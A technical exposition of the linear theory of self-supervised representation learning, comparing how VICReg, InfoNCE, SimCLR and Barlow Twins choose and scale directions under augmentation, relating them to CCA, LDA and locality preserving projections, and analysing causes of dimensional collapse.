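It is easiest to see which directions survive training if we replace the spreading part of the loss with a strict rule that every output has variance 1 over all the views and no two outputs are correlated. VICReg approaches this rule as the weights of its variance and covariance terms grow. Van Assel and colleagues solved the resulting problem exactly for a linear encoder. Most of the softer losses, which only penalize violations of the rule, keep the same directions but with different variances.

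### The solution with a fixed covariance

The task for an encoder with k outputs is to

minimise E‖Wv − Wv′‖² subject to WTWᵀ = I.

The distance equals 2 Tr(WAWᵀ). Since A = T − B and the constraint fixes Tr(WTWᵀ) at k, the distance also equals 2k − 2 Tr(WBWᵀ). Under the constraint, bringing views of the same input together is therefore equivalent to spreading the average views of different inputs apart.

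The next step is to get T out of the constraint. Let T^(1/2) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as T and the square roots of its eigenvalues, let T^(−1/2) be its inverse, and write W = VT^(−1/2). (The inverse exists only if the views vary in every direction, so any direction without variance has to go first.) The encoder now works in two stages. It whitens the views, which gives them variance 1 in every direction, and then applies V. The constraint becomes VVᵀ = I, which means that the rows of V are perpendicular arrows of length 1. The quantity to maximise becomes Tr(VRVᵀ), with

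R = T^(−1/2) B T^(−1/2).

R is the between-sample covariance of the whitened data, with eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … and eigenvalues r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ …. Whitening makes the total variance along each eigenvector 1, so each eigenvalue is the share of that variance that lies between inputs, which is the view correlation r.

What remains is a budgeting problem. If hᵢ is the squared length of Vqᵢ, then

Tr(VRVᵀ) = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + ….

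Because the rows of V are perpendicular and of length 1, each hᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The encoder has k units to distribute, at most one per direction, and the sum is largest when they all go to the k largest values of r. The best encoder is therefore

W = U Q_kᵀ T^(−1/2),

where the columns of Q_k are q₁, …, q_k and U is any k × k rotation or reflection. The views stay apart by 2(1 − r₁) + … + 2(1 − r_k).

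Van Assel and colleagues derive this formula with Lagrange multipliers. One line of their proof has T^(1/2) where it should have T^(−1/2), but the theorem is correct. Because the matrix U is free, individual outputs have no meaning of their own. Training can mix the kept directions in any way that preserves the covariance, and a linear probe can undo the mixing.

With two outputs, the encoder in the four-direction example keeps background (r = 0.9) and shape (r = 0.8). It divides background by √10 and shape by √5, and the remaining distance is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The distance would be 1.0 for background with fine detail and 1.7 for background with colour. A third output adds fine detail. A fourth adds colour at full variance, even though three quarters of that variance is augmentation noise, because the constraint requires a fourth uncorrelated output and colour is the only direction left.

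### Stability instead of size

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to compress data linearly, keeps the directions with the largest variance. On the augmented data, it ranks the four directions by t and keeps colour (t = 24) and background (t = 10). It would keep the same two on the average views, where background has variance 9 and colour 6. Ranking by r instead keeps background and shape, although shape has a total variance of only 5.

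The ranking by r also doesn't depend on units. If we multiplied the fine detail by ten, its variances would grow from 0.6 and 0.4 to 60 and 40. PCA would then rank it first, but its r would still be 0.6. More generally, any invertible linear change of the inputs leaves the eigenvalues of R unchanged, because T and B change together. Reconstruction methods fall between PCA and ranking by r, since their linear solution ranks directions by b/√t when A and B share eigenvectors.

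So the designer of the augmentations has a lot of control here, but only if the augmentations target particular directions. Suppose an augmentation adds noise of variance 1 in every direction. Then r = b/(b + 1), which rises with b, so the encoder keeps the largest principal components. In the example these are background (r = 0.9) and colour (0.86), ahead of shape (0.8). *A Probabilistic Model for Non-Contrastive Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a model in which the data are a hidden signal plus noise, and a view is the data plus augmentation noise. It looks for the signal directions that make the observations most likely. When the augmentation noise is equal in all directions, the result is PCA. When the augmentation disturbs only directions at right angles to the signal, the result can differ from PCA, depending on the noise already in the data.

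### Three older methods

Statisticians knew this eigenvalue problem long before self-supervised learning, in at least three forms.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in the 1930s, takes two sets of measurements of the same objects and finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. Balestriero and colleagues note that the solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance after whitening each set. If the two sets are two views of the same inputs, each has covariance T and their cross-covariance is B, so the whitened cross-covariance is R and the canonical correlations are the values of r.

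CCA allows different weights for the two views, whereas most self-supervised methods use one encoder for both. Balestriero and LeCun prove that linear Barlow Twins recovers CCA, and state that the two sets of weights coincide whenever the relation between inputs is symmetric. *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that symmetry is not sufficient. Each view has two measurements with variance 1, and the first measurement of either view correlates only with the second measurement of the other, with correlation ρ. The relation is symmetric because swapping the views leaves these correlations unchanged. Two separate encoders can achieve the correlation ρ twice by pairing the first measurement of each view with the second of the other. A shared encoder achieves ρ for the sum of the two measurements but −ρ for their difference.

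This can happen only if the cross-covariance has a negative eigenvalue. For independent augmentations of one input, the cross-covariance is B, which has no negative eigenvalues, so a shared encoder does as well as separate ones. For pairs from another source, such as neighbouring frames of a video, the cross-covariance may have negative eigenvalues.

Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses labels to find directions w in which the class averages lie far apart compared with the scatter inside each class. It maximises wᵀBw / wᵀAw, where B is the covariance of the class averages and A is the average covariance within a class. Self-supervised learning with a linear encoder is LDA in which every input is its own class and its views are the members. Balestriero and LeCun also prove the converse, that VICReg with a fixed covariance and Barlow Twins both become ordinary LDA if the positive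 pairs are all the pairs of inputs with the same label. With C classes, at most C − 1 directions then have any between-class variance, because the class averages, weighted by class size, must average to the overall mean.

LDA ranks directions by b/a instead of b/t. The order is the same. Any direction w that solves the LDA problem satisfies Bw = λAw for some number λ. Replacing A by T − B and collecting terms gives

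Bw = [λ/(1 + λ)] Tw,

so the same w solves the whitened problem, with r = λ/(1 + λ). This rises with λ, so the two rankings agree, whether or not A and B share eigenvectors. In the example, b/a is 9 for background, 4 for shape, 1.5 for fine detail and 0.33 for colour. The ratio b/a does exaggerate differences near the top. If augmentation leaves a direction alone, b/a is infinite and r is only 1.

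Locality preserving projections (LPP) starts from a graph that links similar inputs and finds the linear projection that keeps linked inputs close together while holding the overall variance fixed. If the graph links only the two views of each input, the average squared difference along the links is 2A and the overall covariance is T. Balestriero and LeCun use this to show that VICReg with a fixed covariance is LPP with a graph made by augmentation.

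But the result depends heavily on where the graph comes from. LPP usually links each input to its nearest neighbours, and distances between raw pictures depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance. Neighbours therefore tend to agree in those directions, which gives the directions a high r and brings the result closer to PCA. Augmentation can treat two pictures as similar even if their pixels differ a lot.

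Because of these equivalences, linear self-supervised encoders share a known weakness of CCA. Chapman and colleagues point out that CCA on a finite sample breaks down when samples don't outnumber input dimensions, giving correlations of 1 for meaningless directions. For example, if each of 2,000 pictures had only one stored pair of views, a linear encoder on 3,072 pixel values could find weights that cancel the difference between the views in every pair. Drawing new augmentations in every epoch makes such accidental cancellation much harder.

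The classical remedy, ridge regularisation, replaces T with (1 − α)T + αI, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the method becomes partial least squares, which ranks features by b, so their size and units affect the ranking again. In the example, colour ranks above shape only when α exceeds 0.97, so a moderate ridge would do little harm there.

The closed form of Van Assel and colleagues is therefore mostly a reinterpretation of an earlier solution. They write it in terms of the augmentation covariance, which the designer chooses, instead of the graph between samples that Balestriero and LeCun used.

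### Why the softer losses agree on the ranking

Practical losses trade spread against agreement instead of fixing the covariance of the embeddings, so they also determine the variance along each kept direction. If an output copies a kept direction with weight w, the embeddings have variance s = w²t along it, of which w²a = s(1 − r) comes from augmentation.

Suppose the spreading part of a loss depends only on the spectrum of the embeddings. If we fix the spectrum and change only which directions receive its variances, the spreading part stays constant. The matching term is twice the sum of s(1 − r) over the directions, where s is a direction's variance. It is smallest when the largest variance goes to the direction with the largest r, the next largest to the next, and so on. (A result of von Neumann on traces of matrix products extends this to encoders that mix directions.) The spectral contrastive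 loss, VICReg with a squared variance term and InfoNCE with Gaussian views all have a spreading part of this kind, so an encoder with k outputs trained on any of them can keep only directions from the top k by r. Finding the variances then takes one small minimisation per direction.

For the spectral contrastive loss, a direction contributes −2rs + s². The minimum is at s = r, where the contribution is −r². The whole result has a neat matrix form as well. With W = VT^(−1/2) as before,

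−2 Tr(WBWᵀ) + Tr((WTWᵀ)²) = ‖VᵀV − R‖² − ‖R‖².

Minimising the loss means finding the matrix VᵀV of rank at most k that lies closest to R. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice keeps the k largest eigenvalues of R and drops the rest. Chapman and colleagues prove this for any pair of matrices like B and T. The deep networks they trained with a loss of this form matched VICReg and Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although their loss has no weights to tune.

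The formula depends on the correction in the previous section. If the second-order term contained A, as it does in Ziyin and colleagues' paper, the variance would be a/t = 1 − r. Colour would then have the highest variance, 0.75, and background the lowest, 0.1.

### VICReg and the weight of invariance

The squared variant of VICReg can be written as

‖WTWᵀ − I‖² + c E‖Wv − Wv′‖²,

where c is the weight of invariance relative to the covariance penalty. A kept direction contributes (s − 1)² + 2cs(1 − r). Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1 − c(1 − r), and since a variance cannot be negative,

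s = max(0, 1 − c·a/t).

At c = 1 the variance is r again, because the loss is then the spectral contrastive loss. At c = 2 background has variance 0.8, shape 0.6 and fine detail 0.2. Colour has variance 0, since 1 − 2 × 0.75 is negative. As c shrinks towards zero, the variance of every kept direction approaches 1, and the solution approaches the one with a fixed covariance. At exactly c = 0 the loss no longer favours high r, so any k whitened directions are equally good.

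Because of this dependence on c, Balestriero and LeCun recommend a high weight on invariance when the positive pairs fit the later task and data are scarce, and a low weight when the pairs fit the task badly. In the example, someone who wants to classify flowers with an encoder trained under colour jitter would do much better with c = 0.1, which leaves colour a variance of 0.93, than with c = 2, provided that the encoder has enough outputs to include colour.

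Their formula for the best linear encoder under this loss corresponds to T^(−1)(T − cA)^(1/2), which gives the variances above. For fewer outputs than inputs, however, they conclude that any k columns of this solution have the same loss, and they take the first k "arbitrarily". That cannot be right, because with the best variances the loss is k minus the sum of the squared variances. At c = 1, the loss is 2 − 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.55 for background and shape, but 1.13 for background and colour. Their theorem for unrestricted embeddings correctly selects the largest eigenvalues.

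The other selections are saddle points, where training may slow down but has a way out. The same theorem describes them as local minima, but Chapman and colleagues prove that every local minimum of this kind of loss is global. For example, if an encoder has settled on background and colour, turning its colour output slightly towards shape lowers the loss. In whitened coordinates, the blend at angle θ has view correlation 0.25 cos²θ + 0.8 sin²θ, which increases as soon as θ leaves zero. How fast training gets out is less certain. The same paper's guarantee of quick convergence relies on a lemma that requires the last kept eigenvalue to be at least 15 times the first dropped one. The example with two outputs doesn't meet this condition, since those eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.6.

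### InfoNCE, SimCLR and Barlow Twins

For small weights and Gaussian data, Ziyin and colleagues' expansion of InfoNCE has a term −rs + s² for each direction, which is minimized at s = r/2. If the loss takes a separate logarithm for each view, the coefficient of s² is ¾ instead of 1, and the minimum is at s = 2r/3. In both cases, the variances are proportional to r.

Substituting s = r/2 into the loss gives −r²/4 per direction, so the global minimum keeps the directions with the largest r. Ziyin and colleagues instead say that it keeps the largest eigenvalues of the matrix in the second-order term, which for InfoNCE is B. That would rank directions by b and keep colour. The mistake probably comes from their printed expression for the loss at its stationary points, which contains T² where the calculation above gives T^(−2).

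The expansion has a more serious limitation: it assumes small weights, and the best weights aren't small. The closed form from the previous section, for Gaussian views and very many negatives, allows a check. A direction contributes

(1 − r)s − ½ log(1 + s) − ½ s/(1 + s).

With x = 1/(1 + s), the minimum satisfies the quadratic x + x² = 2(1 − r), which gives variances of 4.85 for background, 2.27 for shape, 0.91 for fine detail and 0.22 for colour. The approximation with coefficient ¾ is fairly close for colour, at 0.17, but for background it gives 0.6, an eighth of the true value. It orders the directions correctly but badly understates how unequal their variances are, giving background 3.6 times the variance of colour instead of about 23 times. As r approaches 1 the variance grows without limit, because pushing inputs further apart along a perfectly stable direction incurs no penalty.

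SimCLR's rescaling rules out such growth. With the average squared length fixed at ℓ, as in the model of Ziyin and colleagues, and d kept directions with average view correlation r̄, the small-weight form gives

s = ℓ/d + (r − r̄)/2.

Each direction gets an equal share of the length ℓ, raised or lowered by half the amount its correlation is above or below the average, r̄. Its share therefore depends on the correlations of the other directions too. With ℓ = 1 and four outputs, r̄ is 0.64 and colour gets 0.06. If the other three directions were as unstable as colour, then colour would get 0.25.

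Without standardisation, Barlow Twins can reach zero loss on any direction with b above zero (at w² = 1/b) or on any mixture of such directions, so its minimum doesn't determine which k directions the encoder keeps. The choice depends on the order in which training learns them. The variance over all views is s = t/b = 1/r, so the least stable direction has the most variance. Colour would have variance 4, with 1 from differences between inputs and 3 from augmentation noise.

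The table gives the variance of each direction when the encoder has four outputs, and the pair it keeps when it has two.

| Method | Shape | Background | Colour | Fine detail | Kept with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA of the augmented data | 5 | 10 | 24 | 1 | colour, background |
| Fixed identity covariance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | background, shape |
| Spectral contrastive; squared VICReg, c = 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.6 | background, shape |
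| Squared VICReg, c = 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | background, shape |
| InfoNCE, small-weight form (r/2) | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.3 | background, shape |
| InfoNCE, Gaussian closed form | 2.27 | 4.85 | 0.22 | 0.91 | background, shape |
| SimCLR model, ℓ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.23 | background, shape |
| Barlow Twins, not standardised | 1.25 | 1.11 | 4 | 1.67 | any two |

How much the differences within a column matter depends on how the embeddings are used. A linear probe with unlimited weights and plenty of labels can rescale any variance above zero, so a variance of 0.06 is as useful to it as a variance of 4 if the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. It cannot recover a direction whose variance is zero. A direction with little variance has little influence when labels are few, when the probe's weights are penalized, or when embeddings are compared by distance.

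### When outputs repeat each other

The table omits the original VICReg and the ordinary Barlow Twins because their spreading terms depend on individual outputs as well as on the spectrum. These terms penalise overlap between outputs, but only with a finite weight, so the loss can be lower when two outputs encode the same stable direction than when one of them encodes a less stable direction.

Chapman and colleagues write VICReg with weights of 25 for invariance, 25 for variance and 1 for covariance. If the first output copies background, a second output that also copies background adds 9 to the loss, with 5 from the remaining distance between views and 4 from the overlap. A second output that copies shape adds 10, and one that copies colour adds 33, even at its best standard deviation, 0.67. A blend of background and shape adds slightly less than either alone, at about 8.4. Barlow Twins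 behaves similarly. With an off-diagonal weight λ of 0.005, its loss is 0.028 when both outputs copy background and 0.05 when one copies background and the other copies shape.

Chapman and colleagues prove the general result that the best solutions of linear VICReg span directions that CCA would choose, but possibly fewer than k of them. For Barlow Twins, they have only a mix of mathematical and empirical arguments for the same conclusion. The VICReg result qualifies the theorem of Balestriero and LeCun, whose version of CCA forces the outputs to be uncorrelated. The equivalence holds in full only if the penalty on overlap is strong enough to force this too.

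### When the two covariances have different eigenvectors

In every worked example so far, A and B have had the same eigenvectors. Augmentation can then change which principal directions of the data the encoder keeps, and how strongly, but not the directions themselves. When A and B don't share eigenvectors, augmentation also changes the orientation of what the encoder learns, as Ziyin and colleagues note. The solution with R covers this case unchanged, but r can no longer be read direction by direction from a table of variances.

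The next example uses only shape and background, with between-sample variances 4 and 9 as before. Augmentation still adds variance 1 to each, but the two disturbances are now correlated, with covariance 0.8, as they might be if a random zoom affected the object and its surroundings together. Then B has rows (4, 0) and (0, 9), and A has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

The eigenvectors of A are now the two diagonals, along which shape and background change together or in opposite ways. The eigenvectors of B are still shape and background. Solving Bw = λAw gives λ = 33.1 and λ = 3.0, or r = 0.97 and r = 0.75. The weights for the larger value are

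background − 0.91 × shape.

Subtracting shape cancels most of the shared disturbance. This combination has an augmentation variance of 0.37, compared with 1 for background alone, and its variance between inputs rises from 9 to 12.3. The encoder's feature is therefore more stable than either background or shape alone. In the second combination, shape + 0.40 × background, the disturbances add, and r is lower than for shape alone.

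The two sets of weights aren't perpendicular. The method makes the outputs uncorrelated, which is a different requirement when the data vary more in some directions than in others. An encoder with two outputs loses no information from the rotation, since its outputs still span the whole plane and a linear probe can recover both background and shape. But the rotation changes what an encoder with one output keeps. That output depended only on background when the disturbances were independent, and now shape accounts for 27% of its variance between inputs.

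Assuming shared eigenvectors is reasonable for some augmentations. If the covariance of two pixels depends only on their relative position, and we treat the image as wrapping around at its edges, the eigenvectors are always waves of different frequencies. Adding noise with this property to images that also have it therefore doesn't change the eigenvectors. Crops that favour the centre of an image don't have this property, and neither does any augmentation that treats an object and its background differently. For these, the encoder's directions depend on all of A, including its off-diagonal entries, so we can't predict them just by measuring how strongly the augmentation disturbs each principal component of the data.

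## When directions disappear from the embedding

An encoder with four outputs has room for all four directions of the example, yet squared VICReg with c = 2 gives colour a variance of exactly zero. This is dimensional collapse. An encoder with two outputs that keeps background and shape also loses colour, but it hasn't collapsed, because both outputs vary, they are uncorrelated, and there was no room for a third direction.

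Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguished complete collapse from dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the matching term, with 128 outputs after the projector. The embeddings collapsed to a point, which is complete collapse, and a linear probe reached 35.44% accuracy. Standardising each output to variance 1 raised accuracy to 70.85%, but the outputs were nearly copies of one another, with an average correlation of 0.99, which is dimensional collapse. Whitening the outputs removed the correlations and raised accuracy to 84.41%. The training loss rose with each change, from 0 to 7 to 39, so the loss does not show whether an encoder has collapsed.

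In a trained network, few eigenvalues are exactly zero. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore treats a direction as collapsed when its eigenvalue is below a small threshold ε. The paper also shows that a tiny eigenvalue doesn't imply low-rank weights in earlier layers. Full-rank weights can produce one if they act mainly on directions in which their input barely varies.

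### The argument from strong augmentation

Contrastive training can produce embeddings that don't use every dimension, even though the loss pushes unrelated embeddings apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that some values in the spectrum of its 128-dimensional embeddings had dropped to zero. They proposed two causes, the first of which is augmentation that is too strong.

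Their model is a linear encoder W trained with InfoNCE, with additive noise as the augmentation and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Let vᵢ be the view that serves as the anchor for input i, vᵢ′ its positive partner, and vⱼ the negatives. Write pᵢⱼ for the share of negative j in the denominator of the loss for input i, and pᵢᵢ for the share of the positive. Increasing the distance to negative j lowers the loss at rate pᵢⱼ, and increasing the distance to the positive raises it at rate 1 − pᵢᵢ. The gradient of ½‖W(vᵢ − vⱼ)‖² is W(vᵢ − vⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ)ᵀ. Adding up these contributions gives

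dW/dt = WX,

X = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ)ᵀ − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢᵢ)(vᵢ − vᵢ′)(vᵢ − vᵢ′)ᵀ.

The first sum is a weighted covariance of the data, and the second is a weighted covariance of the augmentation. If augmentation is strong enough along some direction, X has a negative eigenvalue there.

The last premise is that X stays fixed during training. The equation then has the solution W(t) = W(0)e^(Xt), so the weights along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue ξ are multiplied by e^(ξt). They grow without limit if ξ is positive and decay towards zero if it is negative. As the weights decay, the variance of the embeddings in that direction also goes to zero.

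Jing and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 inputs and a 16 × 16 weight matrix W. The data had equal variance in all directions, scaled so that the covariance of differences between inputs was the identity. They added noise to eight of the 16 directions, with covariance k times the identity. Strong noise made singular values of W vanish. With this scaling, the eigenvalue in the noisy directions is proportional to 1 − k, so the predicted threshold is k = 1.

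### Why the negatives matter

Ziyin and colleagues object that this competition between data and augmentation can't cause collapse on its own, and that no collapse occurs in the setting of Jing and colleagues. They argue from the cancellation derived earlier for InfoNCE, which leaves only −Tr(WBWᵀ) near W = 0, so every direction in which the inputs differ should grow.

Both papers start from nearly the same formula but reach different results. Near W = 0, all the shares pᵢⱼ are about equal, and X reduces to a difference between two averages. Along one direction, the mean squared difference between an anchor and a negative is 2b plus the noise variance of each. The mean squared difference between an anchor and its positive is just the sum of their noise variances. The anchor's noise appears in both averages and cancels, so the result depends on whether the negatives have the same noise as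 the positives.

| Anchor | Positive | Negatives | X along a direction | X for colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| augmented | augmented | augmented | 2b | 12 |
| clean | augmented | augmented | 2b | 12 |
| clean | augmented | clean | 2b − a | −6 |
| augmented | augmented | clean | 2b − a | −6 |

Ziyin and colleagues augment everything, as in the first row. Jing and colleagues take the negatives from the same branch as the anchor, so their formula covers both the first and third rows. They don't state which case they mean, but their simulation fits only the third, because the simulated data covariance remains the identity however large k is. That would be impossible if the anchors and negatives contained the noise.

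So each paper's result holds for its own loss. Colour shrinks with clean negatives but grows with augmented ones. With clean negatives, a direction vanishes when a exceeds 2b, which means r is below 1/3. Background, shape and fine detail all grow, since their values of 2b − a are 17, 7 and 0.8. Jing and colleagues used SimCLR in their ImageNet experiments, and SimCLR augments every view, so their first mechanism probably doesn't explain the flattened spectrum they measured there.

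Tian (2022), one of their co-authors, reached much the same view in *Toward Better Understanding of Deep Contrastive Learning*, noting that with equal pair weights and a large batch, X becomes the variance of the average views and has no negative eigenvalues. In a small batch, negative eigenvalues can occur by chance. For colour with 32 inputs per batch and Gaussian noise, the entry of X has mean 12 and standard deviation 12, so it would be negative in roughly one batch in six. Fresh noise in later batches averages this out unless X is held fixed.

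Holding X fixed can also lead to the wrong conclusion that a feature vanishes. Suppose all views are augmented and colour has an embedding variance of 1. For Gaussian data and many negatives, the entry of X for colour is then −18. If X stayed at that value, colour would vanish. But X depends on W through the shares pᵢⱼ, and the entry rises as colour's variance shrinks. It reaches zero at a variance of 0.22, the minimum found in the previous section, and is positive below that. The variance therefore shrinks to 0.22 and stays there.

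With clean negatives, the collapse still occurs when X is free to change. Let s be the variance of the clean embeddings along a direction, and let x = 1/(1 + s). Any minimum with s > 0 satisfies x + x² = a/b. Since x is at most 1, the left side can't exceed 2, so the loss is lowest at s = 0 for any direction with a > 2b. Colour has a/b = 3, so its variance in the embedding falls to zero.

Ziyin and colleagues tested their claim on 32-dimensional Gaussian data with noise of increasing variance σ². The eigenvalues of WᵀW fell in proportion to σ⁻⁴ but never reached zero. (The paper's text omits the minus sign.) The difference between a very small eigenvalue and zero may not matter to someone looking at a spectrum. With ε = 0.01, increasing the colour jitter's variance about 22-fold would push colour below the threshold, and the encoder would count as collapsed even though it had lost no direction.

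### Slow growth in deeper networks

*Understanding dimensional collapse*, by Jing and colleagues at Facebook AI, describes a second cause of collapse that requires at least two layers of weights. It also requires X to have no negative eigenvalues, which is the opposite of the condition for the first cause.

Let the embedding be W₂W₁v. The gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights, and the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant throughout training. As both matrices grow, this constant becomes negligible, so the output directions of the first layer line up with the input directions of the second. After that, each direction evolves separately. If σ₁ and σ₂ are its singular values in the two layers and ξ is the value of X along it,

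dσ₁/dt = ξσ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = ξσ₂σ₁².

If the two are equal, their product p, the weight of the whole network along that direction, follows dp/dt = 2ξp², whereas the weight in a single layer follows dp/dt = ξp. The square makes small weights grow disproportionately slowly. For example, if two directions with ξ = 1 start at weights of 0.10 and 0.05, the two-layer network has weights of 1.00 and 0.09 by time 4.5. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 11, while in a single layer it would still be 2.

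In simulations with two 16 × 16 layers, the smallest singular values did lag far behind the rest. More dimensions collapsed when more layers were added, and inserting ReLUs between the layers made little difference.

However, a direction that grows slowly may not be lost. Under InfoNCE with augmented negatives, its entry in X stays positive while its weight is near zero, so it should appear eventually, as in the stepwise learning that Simon and colleagues observed. The number of dimensions that seem to have collapsed then depends on when training stops.

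The loss of directions would be much worse if X were fixed. *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (Tian, 2022) proves that if the pair weights are fixed and the norm of every layer is held at 1, almost all local optima of a deep linear network have rank 1. The objective is then Tr(WXWᵀ), which is largest when every row of W lies along the top eigenvector of X, so only background would survive in the example. In a five-layer simulation, each layer's largest singular value went to 1 and its second largest decayed to 0.

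In real training, the pair weights shift towards pairs with similar embeddings, which works against the collapse. Once background has spread out in the embedding, the pairs that remain close have similar backgrounds but still differ in colour and shape. With Gaussian data, the entry of X for background falls from 18 to 5.5 by the time the embedding variance of background reaches 1, while the entries for colour and shape remain at 12 and 8. Tian leaves the case of changing weights to future work.

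Esser, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Representation Learning Dynamics of Self-Supervised Models*, describe a related failure. Their contrastive loss is the dot product of the anchor with a negative minus its dot product with the positive. For a linear encoder, the average loss is −Tr(WBWᵀ). The outputs don't interact in this expression, so they all follow the same equation and end up with the same feature. Forcing the weight matrices to be orthogonal prevents this, but limiting the overall size of the weights doesn't.

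InfoNCE should not have the same problem. Esser and colleagues infer that it does because Ziyin and colleagues derived the same second-order term for it, but the next term in the expansion, a multiple of Tr(Q²), contains the squared covariance of every pair of outputs, so duplicates raise the loss. Esser and colleagues exempt the spectral contrastive loss for this same reason.

### Normalisation, weight decay and bias

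If plain InfoNCE keeps every direction, collapse must come from something added to it. Ziyin and colleagues look for the cause in the loss near W = 0. If rotating the embedding doesn't change the loss, its expansion around that point has no odd-order terms, so the second-order matrix determines which directions can grow from zero. They prove that every local minimum of their small-weight loss has the highest rank that this matrix and the number of outputs allow. So with enough outputs, a direction with a positive eigenvalue can be missing at a saddle point but not at a local minimum.

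For the SimCLR variant, in which the positive has weight α in the denominator, the paper's condition for losing a direction is (1 − α)a/N ≥ b, where N is the size of the dataset. The paper's appendix prints this inequality the wrong way round. The earlier direct calculation gave no such term, but even if it exists it hardly matters, because at α = 0 colour would vanish only in a dataset of three pictures or fewer.

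Weight decay, a penalty γ‖W‖² included in most training recipes, has a more serious effect. It subtracts γ from every eigenvalue, so under InfoNCE a direction disappears when γ ≥ b. This condition depends on the scale of the data, not on augmentation. As γ increases, fine detail disappears first, at γ = 0.6, then shape at 4, colour at 6 and background at 9, which is the wrong order for recognising objects.

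Normalising the embeddings makes the directions compete. In the model from the previous section, with average squared length ℓ and d kept directions, a direction survives only if

r̄ − r < 2ℓ/d,

where r̄ is the average view correlation. With ℓ = 1 and four directions, the margin is 0.5. Colour is 0.39 below average, so it survives. Tripling the variance of the jitter would lower its r to 0.1 and remove it entirely, which no finite amount of jitter can do under plain InfoNCE. The margin also shrinks as the number of directions grows. In the 32-dimensional simulation of Ziyin and colleagues it starts at 0.06, which may explain why collapse set in long before the noise variance reached 0.2, the smallest variance in their data.

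These formulas assume small weights. In the Gaussian closed form, with the average squared length ℓ fixed at 1, colour has already disappeared from the embedding at the original jitter. Background accounts for 0.52 of the squared length, shape for 0.35 and fine detail for 0.12. Colour returns only when ℓ exceeds about 2.2. Setting SimCLR's temperature to τ has the same effect as giving embeddings a squared length of 1/τ, so in this model colour needs a temperature below about 0.46. At a temperature of 0.1, the length limit makes little difference, and colour keeps about the same variance as under plain InfoNCE. Lowering the temperature therefore looks like a simple way to keep weak directions, though this model fixes only the average length of the embeddings.

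The result about a bias, a constant vector h added to every embedding, is less secure. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that with normalisation and a bias, the weights at every stationary point are the same as without normalisation, as long as their total variance is at most ℓ. Under weak augmentation each direction has a variance of about a half, so at most two directions would fit when ℓ = 1. This conclusion overlooks the solutions with h = 0. The gradient of the length penalty with respect to h is proportional to h, so it is zero at h = 0, and every stationary point of the model without a bias remains a stationary point. In the example, the best encoder that meets their condition has a small-weight loss of −0.38, while one that keeps all four directions with h = 0 has a loss of −0.45. A bias is dangerous when the loss contains only matching and normalisation, because a constant vector of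 the right length then satisfies both.

Some of these results carry over to deep networks. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, using normalisation and weight decay. They then multiplied the larger half of the last layer's singular values by one factor and the smaller half by another, and plotted the loss against the two factors. As augmentation grew stronger, the stability of the origin changed much as in the linear model, from no collapse towards collapse. A vision transformer behaved similarly. The plots cover changes to the last layer only, with the earlier layers frozen after training.

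### Causes in the training process

Training can also end at a point that isn't a minimum. If the weights along an eigenvector of X are exactly zero, dW/dt = WX keeps them at zero, so collapsed encoders are always stationary points, even when the loss is lower nearby. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that large learning rates and small batches could drive training to such points, but don't study this.

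*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proves that embeddings lying on a single line have zero gradient under InfoNCE. It attributes collapse onto such a line to the repulsion between negatives, whereas the usual explanation is the pull between positives. When the learning rate is too high, the repulsion overshoots and shifts the mean of all the embeddings. In the paper's demonstration, the embeddings collapsed onto a line at a learning rate of 1.

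The data can also cause collapse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, study a small model that doesn't collapse when every sample can be classified consistently. Adding a small fraction of samples that can't be classified consistently causes a slow collapse, which begins only after performance has improved. A "stop-gradient", which computes gradients through only one of the two branches, keeps the classes apart. Neither of these causes is visible in A and B, so a good match between augmentation and data doesn't rule out collapse.

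### Collapse on purpose

Since InfoNCE doesn't lose directions by itself, Ziyin and colleagues designed a version that does. Their β-InfoNCE multiplies the spreading term by a number β. To second order, the loss along a direction is

w²[(1 − β)a − βb],

so the direction vanishes when r ≤ 1 − β. (The paper leaves out the β in front of b. With β = ½ the version here gives a threshold at a = b, which agrees with the paper's own statement that collapse occurs when augmentation is as strong as the feature.) For Gaussian data and many negatives, the threshold is exact for weights of any size. Squared VICReg with c = 1/β loses exactly the same directions.

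In the example, any β from just above 0.4 to 0.75 removes only colour, but the other directions lose variance. At β = ½, the variance of fine detail is 0.16, compared with 0.91 under plain InfoNCE. Training also slows near the threshold. At β = 0.8, colour remains but initially grows at a fifth of its usual rate, and at exactly 0.75 that initial rate is zero.

If an augmentation affects every direction equally, changing β cannot remove some directions and keep others. Ziyin and colleagues consider an augmentation that multiplies the whole input by an exponentially distributed random number, as a rough model of changes in brightness. The number's standard deviation equals its mean, so r is ½ in every direction. All directions therefore reach the threshold together at β = ½, and the embedding collapses completely.

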